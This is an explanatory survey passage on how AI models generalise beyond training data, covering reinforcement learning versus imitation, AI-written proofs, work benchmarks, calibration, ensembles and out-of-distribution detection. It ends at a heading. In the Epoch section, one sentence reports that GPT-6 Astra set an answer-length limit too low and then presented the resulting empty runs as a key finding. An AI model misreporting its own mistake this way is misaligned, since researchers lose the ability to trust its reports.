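Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model with 11 billion weights, some imitation training. They then trained it further with either more imitation or reinforcement learning, in which a checking program scored each answer and the model could try again after receiving the program's comments. The table shows results under the changed rules, as the percentage of hands solved in the card game and the percentage of correct steps in navigation.

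| Task | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Every score improved with reinforcement learning and fell with imitation. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning generalised better when the task looked different, for example when a model trained on black cards had to read red ones.

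The title overstates the result in two ways. After reinforcement learning, the model generalised better than the imitating model but still failed on 85 per cent of the card hands under the new rule. The imitating model's collapse in navigation also probably had more to do with vocabulary than with an inability to choose the right direction. When a turn is needed, guessing among the four relative directions should be right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 1.3 per cent suggests that the model kept giving compass directions, which the test counted as wrong even if they pointed the right way.

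Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues returned to the card game later in 2025, in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, and traced much of the failure to the fixed wording of the training questions. If the stated rule never varies, the model can ignore it. When the researchers varied the instructions during training, models trained by imitation generalised well to rules they had not practised, and adding worked reasoning steps helped with harder problems. This supports the objection to the letter experiments, because in both cases the model could answer the training questions without using the part that later changed.

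Chu and colleagues' own procedure also needed imitation, because without it the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work. The contrast between the two methods is therefore weaker than the slogan suggests, though reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, clearly requires a reliable way to score answers.

### Solutions that nobody had published

By late 2026, language models were solving problems whose answers could not have been in their training text. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). It implies that no method can compute the permanent, a function of a matrix, using a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in the matrix's size. A day later, OpenAI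 released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). By this result, multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have been wrong.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also reports that the model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. This is a different kind of achievement, because mathematicians had published the proof in the 1990s and the model had to translate it and fill in the details.

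When a theorem is new, its proof can't have been copied, but the idea behind the proof may have been. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, has already led to such a dispute. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even when nobody disputes the credit, a proof may mostly combine published techniques in a new way.

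### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests a different kind of novelty. Each project includes a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and took the professionals 28.9 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to people or waiting for results, so the index covers only part of remote work.

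In October 2025 the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that this gain alone shows Fable 5.2 can do important tasks that AI could not do before.

Some of the progress during the year came from the software around the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a July evaluation by the Center for AI Safety in which an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, reached 16.1 per cent. One agent did the work and another checked it as a demanding client would, opening the files and returning them for correction until it accepted them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to 150 dollars on a project, and the other models 50. The evaluators completed only 218 of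 the 240 projects for Fable 5, but its rate would still have been 14.6 per cent if it had failed the other 22.

The projects are private, so the models can't have memorised them, but most are of a familiar kind. A model's training data may include thousands of floor plans that together cover every step of drawing a particular client's house, even if that house isn't among them. The index is good evidence that models can handle new instances and long combinations of steps, but weaker evidence about new kinds of task.

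The research organisation Epoch AI got less favourable results with its own office work, which included data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Hong and colleagues graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard. By then Epoch had dropped the task of making basic charts from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably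 at the first attempt.

### Three explanations

Zhao and colleagues think that language models' apparent reasoning recombines patterns from the training text. If so, accuracy should fall as tasks become less like that text, and a few examples of a new task should restore it. Both happened with the letter puzzles. The proofs of 2026 don't refute the view, because their steps may all have precedents, but that possibility also makes the view hard to test. In the letter language, the researchers could list every combination the models had been trained on and predict which puzzles they would fail. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on much of the written record, so almost any success can be explained afterwards as recombination. Human mathematicians also build most proofs from known techniques, and few people would say that they only appear to reason.

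A more optimistic explanation is that training on enough varied material teaches general procedures, such as breaking a problem into parts, following a stated rule or checking a result. If so, models should also improve on tasks that developers never trained them for, and improve more as training grows in scale and variety. The Remote Labor Index fits this prediction. So does Anthropic's report, quoted by Mowshowitz, that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier models even on tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". But the word "explicitly" leaves open whether the training data included related material. In the letter experiments, larger models were no better at new combinations, but their training data was no more varied, so the result doesn't test the claim about variety.

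Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, distinguish instead between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to compute for a proof or a program and hard to compute for a research plan. A checker also helps after training. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at a proof succeeds. Among 10,000 independent attempts, at least one will almost certainly be right, and the checker will find it. If nobody can check the attempts, a user who receives one of them will almost always get a wrong answer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, according to Live Science.

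If this explanation is right, open-ended work should lag behind, and two sets of results fit that prediction. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues' evaluation project. At Epoch, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. The strongest evidence against a firm limit is the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge each piece of work as a whole and no program can reliably replace them. When the Center for AI Safety tried automated judges in July, the judges overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold. The rise suggests that models can improve rapidly at open-ended work even while they lag at it. The gap could still be growing, because models may have improved even faster on checkable tasks.

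The three explanations can overlap. A model could learn general procedures mainly in areas where answers are easy to check, and assemble them from familiar parts. The results of late 2026 rule out the idea that language models only retrieve stored answers. They are also strong evidence that the letter experiments did not expose a general limit on what these models can do. But they don't show how a model will behave on a task its developers never considered.

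Looking inside the models might help separate the explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can behave identically even though one uses a sound procedure and the other a fragile shortcut. But a description of a model's inner workings may also depend on the data. In their example, a translation model's training text mentions only male doctors and no other men, so a unit that responds to "doctor" would be indistinguishable on that text from one that responds to "male". In a real case they cite, a feature that researchers had linked to refusals in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

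A more direct test would adapt Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment to language. Researchers would remove a whole kind of problem from a large model's training text, leave everything else in place, and measure whether the model could still solve it. This would be harder than removing every storm below a certain pressure, which takes one line of code. To remove every passage that teaches proof by induction, for example, researchers would have to find it under other names, in worked examples, and in computer programs.

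## Confidence scores and how they behave on new inputs

Users usually can't tell how far an input is from the training data, but most models can provide a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. A classifier's confidence score is normally the largest of the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the class scores. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the class scores are, even in an untrained network, so we need labelled data to check whether a confidence of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of being right.

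### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should then be right. Since no finite data set can test this for every p, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

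ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) had OpenAI's language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, with a probability for each. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was faulty. The model worked on the list for about three weeks and resolved 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs in the proof checker Lean.

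| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

In the top row, the contribution is 42/87 × 0.477 = 0.230. Before rounding, the five contributions add up to 0.513, which is very large. If the model's probabilities had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 conjectures. How the list was compiled may explain part of the gap. A forecaster that errs in both directions but keeps only the problems that look promising will end up with more overestimates than underestimates.

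The probabilities were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given a probability of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. The AUC was 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a 71.4% chance of having a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing would give 50%. A mathematician could have used the probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

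The opposite combination is also possible. A network that output 0.342 for every patient at Mount Sinai would be perfectly calibrated there, because 34.2 per cent of the images show pneumonia, yet it could not tell a sick patient from a healthy one. For this reason many researchers prefer the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

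(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest at p = q, so neither exaggeration nor false modesty pays. The model scored 0.351 on the conjectures. Stating 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This is probably because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that image from about 0.105 to 0.010. On new images, the network is also more confident in its wrong answers. In one training run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the loss on the test images rose.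 Later evidence is mixed. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, cite studies that found networks reasonably well calibrated.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same positive number T before applying the softmax. The developer keeps the weights fixed and chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs. With T = 2, a gap of 4 between the scores of two classes becomes a gap of 2, and the confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.88. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Guo and colleagues found this correction surprisingly effective on most of their data sets. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes refinements, including a separate temperature for each class.

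All this assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, held-out and test pairs come from the same distribution. Suppose that answers with a gap of 4 are right 88 per cent of the time in New York, so that T = 2 is correct there. If the images in Indiana are grainier, and answers with the same gap are right only 70 per cent of the time, the network will still give them a confidence of 0.88. The correct temperature for Indiana would be about 4.7, but it can't be worked out from the New York pairs.

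Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a network to classify people as male or female from photographs of faces aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. Answers with at least 99 per cent confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong for the unfamiliar ages as for the familiar ones. Temperature scaling still reduced the number of confident errors, and did best among the methods that need little computation. When a network is overconfident on all inputs, lowering its confidence on all of them helps, even if the correction is too small for the unfamiliar ones.

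### Bayesian networks and ensembles

Training produces one setting of the weights, although many others would have fitted the same pairs and some of them would give a different answer to a new input. A Bayesian neural network takes the alternatives into account. The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution P(w) over settings of the weights. The training data D then change it by Bayes' rule:

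P(w | D) ∝ P(w) × P(D | w)

Weight settings that make the training labels probable become more probable themselves, and the others become less so. For a new input x, the network averages the predictions of all settings, weighting each by P(w | D), the probability of the setting w given the training data D.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for millions of weights. Variational inference replaces P(w | D) with a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction many times, switching off randomly chosen units each time, and averages the results. An ensemble is a cruder method in which the developer trains perhaps five or ten networks on the same pairs from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities.

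Averaging makes it possible to separate two sources of doubt. Let p be each network's probability of pneumonia for a certain image, and p̄ the average over the networks. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side measures the total uncertainty about the label. The average of p(1 − p) is the networks' estimate of the part that comes from noise in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty. The variance measures how much the networks' predictions differ, which reflects uncertainty about the right rule, called epistemic uncertainty.

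Suppose two networks both output 0.5 for a badly blurred X-ray. The total variance of 0.25 is then all noise. If one network outputs 0.99 for a lateral view and the other outputs 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but about 0.24 of the 0.25 comes from their disagreement. Training on more labelled lateral views could reduce that disagreement, but more training data would not make the blurred image any clearer.

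Grefsrud and colleagues use a simpler problem to explain why good calibration doesn't guarantee proper doubt where data are scarce. Suppose s out of N similar patients have a disease. The raw frequency, s/N, is right on average, but after a single sick patient it is 1, which implies complete certainty. A Bayesian estimate that starts with all rates equally likely is (s + 1)/(N + 2). This gives 1/2 before any patient arrives and 2/3 after one sick patient. It also gives 2/3 after 67 sick patients in 100, but the standard deviation is then about 0.05 instead of 0.24. The pull towards 1/2 is a bias and slightly worsens calibration. Grefsrud and colleagues consider it desirable far from the data, and recommend judging estimates near the data and far from it separately.

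### Confidence under artificial shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of these methods on changed data. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways at five strengths each, making 80 versions. In a data set of clicks on online adverts, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones. The table gives the ECE of four methods, taken from the paper's appendix. A quarter of the altered versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

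| Data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advert clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advert clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

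Calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew, and methods that were well calibrated on the original test data usually weren't on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts but did worse than other methods for larger ones. On the adverts it did worse than no correction at all. Ensembles did best on most measures, though dropout had the lower calibration error on the adverts. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium and strong shifts, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't come simply from having more weights.

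These results made ensembles the standard recommendation, but even the best method did not do very well when the inputs belonged to new classes. In one test, networks learned to classify DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and were then tested on a mix of those classes and 60 unknown ones. With the best method, fewer than 65 per cent of the answers with at least 90 per cent confidence were right. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits under strong shifts, but it was hard to get working on larger problems.

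Li and Hoiem found a similar ranking using unaltered photographs of age groups, breeds and species absent from the training data. An ensemble of temperature-scaled networks performed best overall, but it needs ten times as much computation per answer as one network.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is a useful warning only if they differ where they are wrong. The members of an ordinary ensemble share the same architecture, training pairs and type of unit, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training batches. If every training image of a collapsed lung shows a chest tube, every network may learn to identify collapsed lungs by the tube.

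The same can happen outside the range of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained ensembles on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre, and tested them at distances outside the training range. An ordinary ReLU ensemble had an average error of 2.42, and its disagreement was only 9 per cent of that. Its networks continued in straight lines, as ReLU networks do, and in roughly the same direction. They also built an ensemble that computes r exactly and only has to learn how the function depends on it. At new angles, where r stays within the training range, this ensemble's error was about 0.05 and its disagreement was larger than its error. At new distances, its error was 4.88, worse than the ordinary ensemble's, and its disagreement was not a reliable sign of the error.

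Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on three artificial data sets. All were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four that used neural networks, including an ensemble and dropout, consistently became more uncertain away from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three data sets. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows a model of a sine wave that does become more uncertain outside its training range. But in another example from the same work, a network trained on handwritten digits has low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing.

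### A distant question with a known answer

Confidence scores are also commonly based on distance from the training data. Rocha and colleagues devised a case in which both distance and disagreement are misleading. The function is sin(x² + y²), and the 1,200 training points lie in a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2.2 from the centre. The test queries are farther out, between 2.2 and 4.

Let u be x² + y², the squared distance. In training, u runs from 1 to 4.84, and in the queries from 4.84 to 16. The sine repeats whenever u grows by 2π (about 6.28), so a query with u = 8 has the same answer as a point with u = 1.72, which is in the training range. Anyone who recognises that the function repeats can answer 56.3 per cent of the queries from the training data. The other 43.7 per cent fall in a part of the cycle that the training data don't cover.

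Rocha and colleagues ran a program that searches formulas built from a fixed list of operations. It recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points alone, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ on the settled queries. An ensemble of six networks had an average error of 4.43 on the same queries, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The disagreement among the networks was less than a quarter of the ensemble's error, so the ensemble was overconfident.

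The settled queries were on average further from the training data than the others (1.16 against 0.82), and the networks disagreed more about them (0.78 against 0.57). Distance and disagreement distinguished settled queries from the others with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.67, but in the wrong direction. A system that declined to answer distant queries would therefore have declined more often on the settled queries, whose answers the data already contained.

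This is good evidence that a question can be far from the data and still answerable, but weaker evidence against using distance to warn that the ensemble may be wrong. The ensemble's error was 4.21 on the unsettled queries and 4.43 on the settled ones, so a user would have lost nothing by ignoring its answers to both. The two scores ranked the queries backwards only when judged by what a better model could have worked out.

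The formula search also depends on its assumptions. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from its list of operations, it returned a wrong formula that still beat the next-best formula by a clear margin. The only sign of the error was that the formula fitted the training points much less closely than it should have. That check works well for noise-free data but would be harder to apply to X-rays.

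### What a language model's confidence can refer to

A language model already computes a probability for each token, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for example, give 0.65. But this is the probability of one particular wording. A model that is sure the capital of France is Paris may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and many longer sentences, so each wording gets a low probability. Longer answers also get lower products, which researchers partly correct by averaging over the tokens. Training on human ratings can distort the token probabilities. Companies also often don't give users access to them, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

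Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is easier. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. With four options, guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the models did worse than random guessing. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

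Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 scored better with more reasoning. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these results don't rank the models by calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence is not inevitable.

Not all newer models are well calibrated. In September 2026, the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reported that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores fell between 90 and 100 per cent, so a user could hardly use them to tell which answers were more likely to be right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence in the test was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

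The gap for GPT-5.6-sol is about 16 points on questions with known answers, compared with 51 points for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures. This fits the pattern that confidence becomes less reliable as questions get further from a model's training. The comparison is loose, though, because on the conjectures the model had to predict whether it would succeed before trying, which is harder than judging a finished answer. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof.

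### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident false statements to both stages of training. The initial training fits the model to the statistics of what people write. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the rate of errors about such facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model should be expected to give false birthdays at least 20 per cent of the time after initial training, even if every statement in the text is true. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fit the text very poorly.

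Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and honesty is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs c points instead, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − c(1 − p)

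which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, guessing pays only above 75 per cent. Kang and colleagues' image classifier, which learned to decline unfamiliar images, had a penalty of 4, so its threshold was 80 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring in this way because they think a few extra tests for false statements would have little influence on developers. Their argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it doesn't by itself explain a stated confidence of 98 per cent, because a model could guess to earn the point and still state a low confidence.

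### Agreement between repeated answers

A program can also put the same question to a model several times and check whether the answers agree. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2023 called semantic entropy. The program groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and computes

−Σ (share of answers in group g) × ln(share of answers in group g)

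The result is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.50 if eight agree and the other two share a different meaning, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

Two examples from Kalai and colleagues show where the entropy of repeated answers reveals an error and where it fails to. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. The entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, which is the highest possible for three answers and a clear warning. They also asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the right answer is 1. With only two distinct answers, the entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, and it would be 0 for a model that always answered 2. Repeated answers from one model share all its training, so they are even more prone to shared errors than answers from an ensemble, and their agreement can rule out random guessing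 but not a consistent error.

### Learned judges of correctness

The remaining approach is to train a second network to predict whether the first one's answer is right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) give the second network a language model's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. They train it on questions with known answers, labelling each of the model's answers "right" or "wrong". On chess puzzles, the second network had an AUC of 0.76 when trained on 100 examples and 0.96 when trained on 50,000.

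Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested ways to choose which of a weak model's answers to train a stronger model on, which gives an indirect comparison of confidence scores. They used each method to select 50,000 answers to chess puzzles from a model with 0.6 billion weights, then trained a 14-billion-weight model on each selection. The larger model solved 44.1 per cent of new puzzles when the judge selected the answers, 37.5 per cent with token probabilities, 33.4 per cent with stated confidence and 38.1 per cent with random selection. Neither token probabilities nor stated confidence did better than random selection, though such a small model's confidence is weak evidence about that of current large models.

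The judge's own reliability depends on where its training examples came from. The table gives averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Judge trained on | Tested on | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the same benchmark | Multiple-choice questions | 0.817 | 0.015 |
| MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark | Multiple-choice questions | 0.921 | 0.026 |
| Chess puzzles | Multiple-choice questions | 0.556 | 0.034 |

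The judge did no worse on a new benchmark in the same format. When trained on MMLU, it even did better on average than judges trained on the benchmarks themselves, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute to MMLU's roughly 100,000 training examples, against 1,000 to 10,000 for most of the others. Its AUC ranged from 0.76 on questions about social situations to 1.00 on elementary science. After training on chess, however, the judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

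The judge's calibration error barely changed. Its ECE of 0.034 would be excellent compared with the values in Ovadia and colleagues' table, but the judge probably achieved it by scoring most answers close to the average success rate, much like a network that outputs 0.342 for every patient. A developer who checked only calibration would have deployed this judge.

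## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to warn that an image or text comes from a source other than the training distribution. It rates the input, unlike a confidence score, which rates the network's answer. Most detectors are added to a trained network without changing its weights.

The network first processes the input x as usual. From its outputs or internal numbers, the detector computes a score S(x), which should be higher for stranger inputs, and compares it with a threshold τ. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, write the rule as

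flag x if S(x) > τ, otherwise accept it

Developers rarely know what unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so they usually set the threshold τ using familiar ones. For example, they might set it so that 5 per cent of held-out familiar inputs score above it.

### False alarms and misses

The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, here 5 per cent. The miss rate is the share of foreign inputs that it accepts. Many papers call the miss rate at this threshold "FPR95", a false positive rate, because they count "familiar" as the positive result. The AUROC, or AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. Here it is the probability that a random foreign input scores higher than a random familiar one.

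The value of a flag depends on how common foreign inputs are, even though these measures don't. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, describe the inputs met in use as a mixture in which an unknown share is foreign. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 X-rays, 100 of them foreign, through a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar X-rays and misses 20 per cent of foreign ones. It flags 80 foreign X-rays and 495 familiar ones, so 86 per cent of its flags are false, and staff might soon start ignoring them. If half the X-rays were foreign, the same detector would flag 4,000 foreign and 250 familiar ones, and only 6 per cent of its flags would be false.

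### Scores from a classifier

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest score in 2016, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = the largest p(c|x) over all classes c

The detector uses the classifier's ordinary confidence and flags the input if it is low. This works to the extent that networks are less confident on unfamiliar images, as Hein and colleagues' network trained on CIFAR-10 was on images of house numbers.

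The energy score uses the class scores f_c(x) before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −ln Σ e^(f_c(x))

High energy counts as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, while energy also depends on their overall level. With two classes, scores of 10 and 8 give the same maximum softmax probability (MSP) as scores of 2 and 0, which is 0.88, but the energies are −10.1 and −2.1. The second energy is higher because that input provides less evidence for either class.

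The Mahalanobis score uses features, usually the numbers in the last layer before the class scores. The developer runs the training images through the network and calculates the average features μ_c of each class, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these averages. For an input with features z, the score is

M(x) = the smallest (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) over all classes c

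This score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to the usual variation in the features. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 5 from the average adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second.

The formula assumes that each class forms an ellipsoid of roughly the same shape. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by measuring a new input's distance to the closest training features, but it has to store all the training features. As a compromise, Yahiaoui and colleagues group similar training images, record the lowest and highest value of each feature in every group, and count how many of a new input's features fall outside these limits.

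Earlier layers can contain useful information too. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) applied the energy formula to every layer of a CIFAR-10 network. At the output layer, the average AUROC was 0.876 for image collections similar to CIFAR-10 (near OOD) and 0.912 for very different ones (far OOD). Choosing the best hidden layer in hindsight raised these figures to 0.903 and 0.960. But which layer was best depended on the unfamiliar images, and none of the three methods tested for combining layers without hindsight beat the output layer on average.

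No detector is best for every network. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Average detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76.2 per cent, the standard network's accuracy, then declined slightly. Some techniques that raise accuracy also compress the features and class scores, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

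### Why foreign images can look more likely

A generative model learns the distribution of the training images and can assign a probability density p(x) to a new one. Flagging images with low density can miss unfamiliar images, because the model can assign them a higher density than the training images.

Suppose a model correctly describes the 1,000 pixels of each training image as independent and normally distributed around mid-grey, with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of an image's density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared deviations from mid-grey. For a typical training image, this sum is about 1,000, so the log density is about 500 below the constant. For a nearly uniform grey image that deviates by 0.1 at each pixel, it is only 5 below. The model therefore assigns the grey image a density about e^495 times that of a typical training image, although the training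 source would practically never produce such an image.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add that density reflects distinctions the user may not care about. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the training data, but there are 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, though neither is unlike the training data.

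By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. Another of Li and colleagues' examples shows that a better model of the training data can be a worse detector. The familiar inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the foreign ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar inputs ranks numbers by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, ranks larger numbers as stranger and gets 0.92, the best possible result.

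This also happens with real images. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the score. The score worked reasonably well on nature photographs from iNaturalist but failed badly on close-ups of textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies without having trained on them. *DUO* (2026) combines two signals from a diffusion model and reports an average AUROC of 0.835 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.794 for an earlier diffusion-based detector.

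### Odd features and undecided labels

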